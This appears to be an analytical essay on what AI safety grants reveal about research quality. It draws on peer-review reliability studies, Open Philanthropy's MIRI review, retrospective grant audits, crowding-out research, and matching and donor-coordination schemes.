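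The second-phase award helps show whether certification or the money itself was responsible. Firms must pass another review to get this much larger award, so it should certify them at least as well as the first. Yet Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that it had no measurable effect on venture capital. This fits Howell's view that the first grant helps by paying for a prototype, which investors can then judge for themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because almost 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and Howell found signs that weaker firms were more likely to apply.

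In slides presented to the National Academies, Howell also reported that the effects were much stronger for first-time winners and stronger for younger firms. That could support either explanation, since a new firm is short of both money and reputation.

### Applying this to AI safety funders

The previous section's example assumed that a funder approves 60% of strong groups and 15% of weak ones, a ratio of 4. The science studies give a rough idea of whether that ratio is realistic. Suppose again that 20% of groups are strong, and that a funder supports the 20% with the highest scores.

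With three reviewers as consistent as those in the UK study, the average score has a reliability of about 0.49. If what the reviewers agree on is research quality, the average score correlates with quality at about 0.7 (the square root of 0.49). Assuming scores and quality both follow bell curves, the funder would support 56% of strong groups and 11% of weak ones, and 56% of the funded groups would be strong. If the correlation is only 0.2, as the NIH citation data suggest, the funder would support 28% of strong groups and 18% of weak ones. A funded group would have a 28% chance of being strong, compared with 20% for a group picked at random.

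The true figure for public science panels is probably between these two. The higher figure depends on the assumption that reviewers share no mistaken beliefs. Citations are treated as a perfect measure of quality in the lower one, but they are also affected by luck, fashion and the size of a field. If the true figure is close to the lower one, a grant is almost no evidence that the research is good.

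AI safety funders may do better than public panels because they often know their applicants, while NIH reviewers rely mostly on the written application. There is a little evidence that informed discretion helps. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores so poor that NIH officials must have made an exception to fund them, and these grants did better than their scores predicted. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves. A study described by Wang found that they tended to pick proposals that divided the reviewers, without significantly worse short-term performance.

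Judging an organisation may also be easier than judging a project. Of the criteria Forscher and colleagues studied, reviewers agreed most about the investigator and much less about the significance of the research. That suggests AI safety funders would agree more about whether a team is competent than about whether its agenda matters. But reviewers may agree about people because they count the same publications and past grants, and the Dutch study shows how misleading past grants can be.

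Personal knowledge can also make reviewers less independent. The formula for averaging reviews holds only if their errors are unrelated. If three evaluators in the same social circle have all heard the same story about a group, their average is hardly more reliable than one opinion, even if they agree closely. Public agencies usually try to exclude reviewers with close ties to an applicant, whereas AI safety regrantors often fund people because they know them.

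Citations are a worse measure for AI safety than for medicine, partly because some groups publish mainly on their own websites. An evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model could be worth more than a hundred cited papers, and a careful demonstration that a popular safety method doesn't work may get few citations if people stop using the method. An AI safety funder might therefore have chosen well even if its grants scored badly on citations, and heavily cited work might make no difference to safety.

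Some of the evidence on the effects of winning a grant applies better to AI safety groups than the rest. An academic who narrowly misses a grant often still has a salary and a laboratory, which may be why the NIH grant added so few papers. A small nonprofit that misses one may have to close, so it is more like the energy firms Howell studied. A grant could therefore greatly increase the amount of research an AI safety group produces, even if the funder could not tell which groups were better.

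## What the record of AI safety grants shows about quality

Public science agencies can compare reviewers' scores with thousands of later results. AI safety funders have published much less, and no such comparison seems to exist for their grants. The most detailed record covers one group, MIRI, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed in 2016 before first funding it.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

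MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

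Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the four results that existed as papers went to two of them for review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, wasn't written up yet and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. By comparison, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had at most 36 minutes per application if they kept to the official hours.

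The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

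Those doubts have held up fairly well. Deep learning produced today's most capable systems, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since come to feel that their alignment research failed. The research may still have been worth trying.

### Why MIRI got a grant anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It published its reasons at length.

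Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict on MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to check its work. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy expected the money to bring more people into the field and to support an unusual point of view. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for its early writing on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

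Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This was about what it expected to give strong academic groups, but it warned that it didn't consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs, so comparing only the amounts would have misled a donor.

### MIRI's predictions and replies

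Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted the content of the outside reviews before they came in. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes those predictions and his replies to the reviewers.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
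| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% |

If the four verdicts were independent, these figures imply an even chance that no paper would get a good one. Soares was roughly right about the overall reception but gave the self-reference paper, the last in the table, only a 10% chance of success, and it did best.

MIRI thought reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the background to see why the problems mattered. If, for example, reviewers dislike 80% of MIRI's good papers and 90% of its bad ones, an unfavourable review barely lowers the odds that a paper is good (it multiplies them by 80/90, or 0.89), while a favourable one doubles them. MIRI's position is coherent, but any group with weak research could make the same argument, and a funder that always accepted it could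 never learn from a bad review.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting by itself. *Inductive Coherence* described a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* described a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π considers a distant digit equally likely to be 3 or 5. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Soares later thought the papers were a poor choice for outside reviewers.

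Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to strategy. He thought making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers expected. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first more easily than they believed. Reviewing the mathematics more carefully wouldn't have settled either point.

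### The larger grants that followed

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* gives two main reasons for increasing its grant to MIRI. The first was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very highly of it. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder looking for rare, large successes. The second reason was unrelated to the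 quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, on the advice of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, and viewed the pros and cons much as before. Its 2020 award was larger still. In its published reasons up to 2019, the funder described one excellent review and a lot of continuing doubt, so the amounts alone could give the false impression that it was becoming steadily more convinced by the research.

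A funder may make a grant because it has hope for an idea that will probably fail, because it wants to hedge against its own mistakes, or because it respects a group's influence on other people. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were decent evidence that MIRI mattered to the field but weak evidence that its papers were good. MIRI may be an extreme case, since few groups are as hard to assess, but these motives are common. EA Funds, for instance, describes the money from its new Transformative AI Fund as "tolerant of failure".

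### Checking grants afterwards

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked how grants from two of the fund's rounds had turned out after at least two years. Sempere briefly searched Google and two web forums for each grantee, with little outside help. Sempere set aside five grants for possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had done relative to expectations.

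| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but said it could be about right for a fund that takes big risks.

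The share of grants that met or beat expectations stays at 48% if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, and rises to 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, then followed up on some grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The review is also only partly about research. Its two published examples are a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment and a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 for Miles, which Sempere rated as better than expected, though view counts don't measure whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher. The evidence about the Moscow centre came largely from its organiser.

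Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Donors choosing grantees can often check for this experience without knowing who else has funded an applicant. However, the review can't show whether the fund chose well, because it doesn't cover what happened to any of the applicants the fund turned down.

*Review of past grants* is a critical 2024 forum post about the grants database of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Its main example was a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the writer could find no mention of the game online. The complaint is fair, but the writer checked only some of the grants in the database, so the post doesn't establish how common such cases were. A manager of the fund agreed that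 the fund should publish more evaluations. It had already commissioned some and was unhappy with the results.

In 2023, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, compared Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund with the Long-Term Future Fund (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*). The evaluators had about ten researcher-days for each organisation and spent much of that time on planning and correspondence. They saw nearly the full case for several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants, and the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations.

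Townsend thought Longview had the better procedures, but found no justifiable reason to expect an extra dollar to do more good at one fund than at the other. Giving What We Can therefore planned to split its money equally between them. In one case, the evaluators could compare Longview's forecasts with the grantee's results, which met or exceeded them. Longview normally checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant, so most projects that went badly enough to lose support were not checked. The evaluators saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. They also had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund and used to write its public reports.

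This mainly assessed how the funds made decisions. Open Philanthropy looked back at its early grant through the Future of Life Institute in a similar way, crediting a staff member with fixing budgets that would otherwise have reduced the value of about ten projects. Good procedures are a reason to expect good research, but they don't guarantee it.

An evaluation can also go out of date when a fund's team changes. *Closing the LTFF*, the managers' announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026, attributes its track record mostly to the judgement of particular people. The successor fund has a new team, so Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* doesn't extend the 2023 conclusion to it. Giving What We Can hopes to evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Until then, even this professional evaluator has little evidence besides grants, and it counts the old managers' decision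 to hand over roughly $1 million as a positive signal.

### Manifund's successes

In a 2026 fundraising appeal for its regranting programme, Manifund described some of its best grants. The first was $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, which helped to start Timaeus. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, which has the $160 million award from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that if the grant had been an investment, its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than it has spent on all its regrants.

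That calculation treats Resolution's grant like the share price of a start-up. It may be good evidence that the regrantors spotted people whom a much bigger funder would later want to support. It shows that the research is good only if we assume that Coefficient Giving chose well, which is in doubt. Resolution also has founders and staff from elsewhere, and $52 million of its award is conditional.

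Some of the other examples are better evidence because people outside philanthropy used the work. Neuronpedia, which got its first funding from Manifund in 2023, makes tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, and Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them. A $190,000 regrant paid for a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Researchers now use the set as a standard test when they try to remove such knowledge from models. Robert Long received $7,200 for five weeks' work on AI consciousness and later founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

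The list of successes contains seven projects, which received about $741,000. By mid-2026 Manifund had given $5.1 million to 201 projects, so the list covers 3.5% of the projects and about 15% of the money. It doesn't cover the other 194 projects, so the success rate could be 3.5% or higher. A funder that picked projects at random would also have had some successes. If 5% of the projects in a pool were going to succeed, 201 random picks would include about ten of them, which is more than the seven listed.

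Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because most of the benefit comes from rare hits. This is reasonable if those hits are valuable enough and wouldn't have happened without Manifund. The second condition is doubtful for Apollo Research, which, as Manifund acknowledges, had already raised about $2 million elsewhere before it received $335,000 from regrantors. Even if the programme is well worth its cost, an average grant from it may be weak evidence of the recipient's quality, so the argument doesn't help a donor assess any of the other 194 recipients.

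Manifund also asked an AI model to rank all its regrants in retrospect, and six of the model's top eight appear among Manifund's highlights. But the model had information about which groups had become well known. Manifund publishes every regrant, so an outsider could examine all 201 projects.

### Refusals and a withdrawal

The Long-Term Future Fund turned down Apart Research in 2025 because it was short of money and because of the amount requested. Apart says its application was the second-highest rated of those the evaluator had handled. Four Manifund regrantors then gave Apart about $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, who praised how well Apart had carried out its programme.

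Apart had an obvious interest in telling it this way, and the fund hasn't published the rating. But the story is plausible, because the fund said similar things about other applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes disguised versions of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, such as one for a six-month stipend to research detecting deception. The fund told donors that more money would pay for projects of roughly similar or slightly lower quality. A rejection near that line therefore mostly reflects how much money the fund had.

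In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of his public statements rather than his research. A funder can have good reasons to consider what its grantees say in public, but the withdrawal was not evidence against Wentworth's research. A donor who looked only at who had been paid would have mistaken it for such evidence. Conversely, MIRI received a grant in 2016 despite a largely unfavourable review.

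### Papers, users, replication and critics

Besides grants, the most familiar evidence a donor can look at is peer review, which in MIRI's case worked reasonably well as a test of technical skill. The self-reference paper, which had appeared in the proceedings of a computer science conference, was also the one that most impressed the outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy's advisers still doubted that it addressed a problem practical AI systems would have. Conference reviewers mostly check whether work is sound and new, and a paper can be both without making AI safer.

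Use by AI companies and governments comes closer to testing whether research matters. An engineer who relies on a tool will usually notice if it doesn't work, and its use by several competing companies on their own models is probably better evidence of its usefulness than any grant. Use is harder to interpret for evaluations, because a company might prefer an outside evaluator who is unlikely to embarrass it. This is less of a problem for METR's paid advice to the European AI Office, which has no model of its own to defend. Nobody can yet use theoretical research meant for future systems, so a lack of users is only weak evidence against it.

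Replication tests whether a result is correct. It suits experiments and public datasets like Manifund's 3,600 questions, which anyone can run again. Replication wouldn't have settled the argument about MIRI, because hardly anyone thought the proofs were wrong. Funders don't seem to spend much on it. Of the 146 regrants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, one was $5,000 for stress-testing methods for auditing AI models, and few of the others appear, from their titles, to check someone else's findings.

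Published criticism can be the most informative evidence of a group's quality, especially when the group replies. In the MIRI reviews, an outside professor or student complains that MIRI's researchers "have no real computer science sensibilities", admits to having read its other papers only quickly, and expresses enthusiasm for the general area. Soares replies that MIRI deliberately picks problems that don't suit established methods. Reading such exchanges takes much longer than reading a list of funders, but readers can learn which objections the group has answered. A lack of published criticism is less informative, because small groups may have escaped notice and researchers may hesitate to criticize people who advise their own funders.

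### The study nobody has done

A proper test would have assessors judge the later work of people a funder supported and people it narrowly rejected, without knowing who was funded. The grantmaking.ai round could be a starting point because its reviews are published, but it is small. Suppose 45% of funded applicants go on to do good work, compared with 30% of those narrowly rejected. A study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With grantmaking.ai's 33 funded projects and 58 that reviewers endorsed but that weren't funded, the difference would have to be about 30 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

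The closed Long-Term Future Fund would be a better source, because it made 100 to 200 grants a year for most of its life and knew which applications it had nearly accepted. It has given Lightcone Commons almost all the applications it had permission to share, so at least some of the records are in usable form.

The study would have to do several things:

1. Collect the scores that evaluators gave before the decision. This rules out some funders. Townsend found that Longview had no fixed metric or cutoff, and many AI safety grantmakers don't use written scoring criteria at all.
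2. Ask every applicant for their best work two and five years later, including unpublished work, and pay them for their time. Otherwise the study would repeat Sempere's problem with people who leave no trace online.
3. Keep people who left the field in the results, as having produced nothing further. Dropping them would make the rejected group look better than it was.
4. Remove names and thanks to funders before at least three assessors score each piece of work.
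5. Record all the money applicants received elsewhere, since many rejected people find another funder.

Assessors would recognise some of the work because the field is small. They could report which work they recognised, and the researchers could check whether excluding those scores changed the results.

As in the science funding studies, comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would mostly measure the effect of the money. To test whether the funder can recognise quality, the researchers would have to check whether applicants with higher original scores went on to do better work, looking at funded and rejected applicants separately. The rejected group would need to include some clear rejections as well as near misses. If the funder were willing to choose between borderline applicants by lottery, the effect of the money would be easier to measure, because chance alone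 would decide who received it.

Assessors disagree, so the study would probably need more than 320 people. If three assessors were as consistent as the reviewers in the UK study, it might need about 640. Having the three assessors spend two hours each on every applicant, at $100 an hour, would then cost $384,000. That is less than 0.04% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The results would apply mainly to small grants. Coefficient Giving finds most of its largest grantees itself, and there is no similar group that was narrowly rejected to compare with Resolution.

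## Whether a grant attracts or displaces other donations

Many donors look at who has already given when they choose a group, so a large grant can attract them or put them off. A grant "crowds out" other donations when it causes other donors to give less, and "crowds in" donations when it causes them to give more.

A grant may displace other donations because donors think the group no longer needs their money, or because the group stops asking for it. It may attract donations because donors take it as an endorsement, or because it makes a project viable. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an overview by the economist James Andreoni, explains why viability matters. Suppose a laboratory needs $500,000 before it can open. A donor with $50,000 has no reason to give unless other people will supply the rest, and if every donor thinks this way, nobody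 gives. After a first gift of $450,000, that donor's $50,000 is enough to open the laboratory. But a gift that large can signal quality too, so a later rise in donations doesn't show why the other donors gave.

### Charities that stop asking

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in human services, housing and community work. Directly comparing government grants with donations would be misleading because an event such as a hurricane can increase both. The paper therefore looks at changes in grants that resulted from the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which should have little direct effect on private donors.

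They estimated that an extra $1,000 in government grants had these effects on a charity:

| Effect | Change |
|---|---:|
| Spending on fundraising | −$141 |
| Donations lost through less fundraising | −$798 |
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$41 |
| Total change in donations | −$757 |

After saving $141 on fundraising, the charity was only $384 better off. Cutting fundraising looks like a poor decision, since each dollar spent on it brought in more than five. But managers often dislike fundraising, and charity watchdogs give low ratings to organisations that spend a lot on it.

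The $757 estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $180 to $1,335. It falls to $548 without crime and legal charities and rises to $1,262 with environmental ones. The explanation is more robust than the amount, because reduced fundraising accounted for at least 72% of the lost donations in every version Andreoni and Payne tried.

Fundraising less after receiving a grant can't do much harm to an AI safety group that never asks the public for money. This mechanism fits MIRI better, although its 2021 windfall came largely from donors rather than a government. MIRI's donations dwindled while it lived on that money and hardly asked for more, then recovered when it appealed to the public again in 2025, so some of its supporters had probably just been waiting to be asked.

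Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2012) also used a large set of tax returns, but found that government grants attracted private donations. The effect was larger for younger charities, as one would expect if donors know less about them and learn more from a grant. Most AI safety groups are young, so this result would be good news for them. However, young charities are often growing quickly, and growth can bring in grants and donations at the same time. In Andreoni and Payne's data, too, donations rose slightly with grants until they corrected for this kind of problem.

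### Why laboratory and real-world results differ

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier research on government support. About two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling as government support rose (crowding out), and one-third showed them rising (crowding in). In experiments, an extra dollar from the government was associated with 64 cents less in donations, while in studies of real-world data it was associated with 6 cents more.

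In a typical experiment, participants receive a small sum to divide between themselves and a shared fund. The experimenter, playing the government, takes part of the money as a tax and puts it into the fund, and participants then choose how much more to add. They know exactly how much the government has contributed, and there are few other donors. Real donors, as De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, know very little about the government funding a charity receives, and they can't respond to a grant they don't know about.

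The laboratory setting also leaves out most of what could cause crowding in. Participants know what the shared fund is worth, so they learn nothing about its quality from a contribution, and the fund has no minimum size it needs to be useful. It also has no fundraiser who might stop asking for donations. Real-world data include all of these factors, but also confounding events such as the hurricanes. The laboratory estimate of 64 cents is therefore fairly reliable but narrow, while the 6-cent estimate is closer to what donors and charities care about but shaky.

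Large AI safety donors are in some ways more like the laboratory participants than like ordinary donors, because there are few of them, they often know one another's plans, and many grants are public. But they are unsure which groups are good, so they can learn more from another donor's grant than the participants could.

### Foundation grants

Most of this research is about government grants, which taxpayers may feel they have already paid for. Other donors have no reason to feel that way about a grant from a foundation such as Coefficient Giving, because it costs them nothing. They might still give less because the group needs less money.

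The few studies of foundation grants suggest that they attract other donations. *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, by the economist Iryna Khovrenkov, examines Canadian charities. An earlier version, in the thesis *Three Essays in Public Economics*, matched social welfare and community charities to the foundations that supported them and estimated that each dollar of foundation money attracted $3.70 in private giving. That effect seems too large to come from a foundation's endorsement alone. Foundations may be good at finding charities whose donations are about to grow anyway, and some grants probably pay for fundraising.

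Different kinds of donors may also react differently. Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* followed more than 6,000 charities for up to 15 years. When a charity received a government grant, gifts from individuals hardly changed, but other charities and foundations gave less, and income from special fundraising activities fell. If the same happens in AI safety, a big grant to a group would lead other institutions to give less, while individuals would give about as much as before. The group would then depend more on its main funder, even if its total income rose.

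### The Gates Foundation's name

The best test of whether a funder's endorsement attracts other donations is an experiment with TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity. Karlan and List (2018), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, compared fundraising letters offering a matching grant from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation with letters offering one from an anonymous donor. The letters that named the foundation raised more money. Since a match from either source adds the same amount to a gift, the foundation's name seems to have made the difference.

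A second experiment compared the Gates match with a letter that mentioned no match. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes experiments on poverty policy, the share of people who gave rose by 80% from a base of 0.5%. That is about four more gifts per thousand letters, and the average gift was no larger. This comparison combines the effects of the name and the match, so the name alone may have had a smaller effect.

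Karlan and List found that the increase in donations from naming the Gates Foundation lasted after the matching period ended. It was largest among people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported. Both findings fit the idea that donors took the foundation's involvement as a sign of quality, though the experiments can't fully rule out that they also enjoyed giving alongside a famous donor.

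The experiments tested whether people trusted the Gates Foundation's judgement, but not whether TechnoServe deserved that trust. Donors' behaviour shows what they believe about a grant, and they may be wrong. The same letters would presumably have worked for a worse charity with the foundation's support. In AI safety, where there is little direct evidence that funders can pick good research, crowding in could spread a funder's mistakes as easily as its good decisions.

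Coefficient Giving is much less famous than the Gates Foundation, and few people outside the field have heard of it. Coefficient's endorsement therefore probably matters most to donors who already follow AI safety. But those donors are also the most likely to wonder whether Coefficient would have provided the money anyway.

### A donation that replaces a grant

Suppose a group's plan for next year costs about $1 million. Coefficient Giving intends to cover most of what other donors don't, and reduces its grant by a hypothetical 80 cents for every extra dollar the group raises. A new donor then gives $100,000.

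| Source | Without the donation | With the donation | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing donors | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| New donor | 0 | $100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | $800,000 | $720,000 | −$80,000 |
| Group's income | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 | +$20,000 |

The donor has in effect given only $20,000 to the group and $80,000 to whatever Coefficient funds next, because Coefficient now has $80,000 more to spend.

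Whether this matters depends on what the donor thinks of Coefficient's other choices. If f is the fraction of the donation that the funder takes back, and v is the value of a dollar spent on the funder's next choice compared with a dollar spent on the group, then a donation of D does as much good as an irreplaceable gift to the group of

D × (1 − f + fv)

With f at 0.8 and v at 0.5, the $100,000 is worth $60,000. Suppose the donor knows of another group that Coefficient would never support, and thinks a dollar there does 70% as much good as a dollar to the first group. A donation of $100,000 to that group is worth $70,000, so the donor should choose it despite thinking the first group is better. A donor with more faith in Coefficient might put v at 0.9. The first donation would then be worth $92,000, so that donor should choose the first group. The two options are equally good when v is 0.625.

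It can be sensible to avoid a group because a big funder likes it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors to use what they know firsthand and to be more willing to give when a cause is hard for big donors to understand. Such a donation is more likely to pay for something that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient is likely to supply over half of the field's funding in 2026, so donors will often have to guess how it would respond to their gifts. Its grants may not respond much to small donations. A funder that is short of staff won't reopen a $20 million grant over a $5,000 donation to the group, but a $1 million gift during negotiations could affect how much it grants. If staff time limits Coefficient's grantmaking, the money it saves may also go unspent for a while, which lowers v.

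GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's funding gap but would prefer the other to pay. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait. While they wait, the charity doesn't know whether it can hire anyone.

GiveWell wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections, to raise $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give $1 million told GiveWell in advance. If GiveWell had taken the gift fully into account, it would have recommended $1 million less from other people, and the gift would have added nothing to the charity's total. If the donor had not told GiveWell, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so the gift added about $500,000.

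A funder's approval can attract other donations or discourage them. In its appeal for donations, Forethought explains why other funders haven't filled its funding gap by saying that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have evaluated and endorsed it, and are pitching it to donors. This might persuade one reader to give but lead another to expect that richer donors will soon fill the gap.

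### Committing first and splitting the bill

A funder can avoid some of these problems by announcing its grants early. In 2014, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, announced its grants to GiveWell's recommended charities before the December giving season, so it could no longer reduce them in response to that season's donations. GiveWell admitted that a donation might still lead to a smaller grant the following year, but thought the link was weak, partly because it usually recommended grants in round numbers.

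In 2015, GiveWell tried an approach it called splitting, in which the main funder pays what it considers its fair share of a funding gap and leaves the rest to others. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) records an economist's view that this was a defensible solution. With splitting, other donors know their money will make a difference, but a good charity is left underfunded if too few of them give.

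The notes also describe a compromise in which the main funder pays half of the gap at once, waits to see what others give, and then pays half of what is still missing. If the gap is $1 million and other donors give $300,000, the funder pays $500,000 and then $100,000, and the charity gets $900,000. If somebody gives another $100,000, the funder's second payment falls to $50,000 and the charity gets $950,000. The charity's total rises by half of the extra donation, compared with a fifth in the earlier example.

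These ideas were for global health charities a decade ago. Coefficient doesn't apply a general 50% limit to AI safety groups now, since it supplies all of Resolution's funding and nearly all of Epoch's. But it still directs small donors to places where they may be useful. Coefficient Giving (2025) published staff suggestions for individual donors and explained that many were included because they suited individuals particularly well, so the list isn't a ranking of Coefficient's best grantees.

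### Matching offers

A matching offer is meant to counter displacement by increasing the main funder's payment when others donate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025, when they made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the money it recommended. Matching pledges accounted for $928,000 of the $1,133,000 it recommended for Palisade Research and $719,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI.

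According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, each applicant proposes its own matching rate. At a rate of 1, SFF's funders pay a dollar for each dollar the group raises. At 0.25, they pay 25 cents, which makes the pledge harder to claim but gives the application a bigger boost in the selection process. The matching is meant partly to bring in more donors and make groups less dependent on SFF.

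SFF's matching rules don't require the match to cause the donation. A gift counts as long as the money arrives after SFF makes the pledge, even if the donor promised it earlier or has never heard of the match. A group that already expects $100,000 from a loyal supporter can use that gift to claim $100,000 from SFF, and the selection software would still count the gift as outside money attracted by the pledge. Groups can set a stricter test by excluding a regular donor from the match, but that makes the SFF money harder to get.

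A small donor's effect also depends on timing. SFF pays nothing for a quarter in which the match is less than $10,000. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had a one-to-one match up to $26,000. If it had raised $9,000 in a quarter, the next $1,000 would have led SFF to pay $10,000. Donations beyond $26,000 would not have been matched. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, told donors that up to $50,000 of its match was still available until 31 March 2026.

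Donations to MIRI's 2025 appeal surged in the last week of the year, just before its match was due to expire. The deadline may have helped, but Americans give a lot in late December anyway, often for tax reasons. Showing that a match attracted new money would take an experiment like the one with TechnoServe, in which only some potential donors hear about the match.

The 2025 matches have ended, because the latest deadline a group could choose was 30 September 2026. SFF's rules allow new matches in later rounds, but exclude donations that come directly or indirectly from a round's own funders. Moskovitz became one of those funders in 2026, so a Coefficient grant paid for with his money would presumably not count towards a match from that year's round, and groups would have to find other donors to claim it.

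Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. This brings more money to the groups Coefficient supports without needing a match, although the same staff still choose the groups.

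## Whether funded groups can stay independent of their funders

Coefficient Giving's staff now choose which groups to fund for other donors as well as their own donors, so their opinions affect many researchers. A group may need independence from a dominant philanthropic funder like Coefficient Giving, from the AI companies whose models it studies, and from the outlook its funders and colleagues share.

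An AI company that pays for research can choose the question or stop the group from publishing the answer. A philanthropist who supplies most of a group's income rarely has to do either, because staff who fear losing the next grant may drop an awkward finding unasked. Funders can also skew the published research without any pressure, by favoring groups that share their outlook. Suppose 50 groups think advanced AI is very dangerous and 50 doubt it, and funders support 40 of the worried groups and 5 of the doubtful ones. About 89% of the funded groups will then publish worried conclusions, even if every researcher is honest.

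### Sponsorship in medicine

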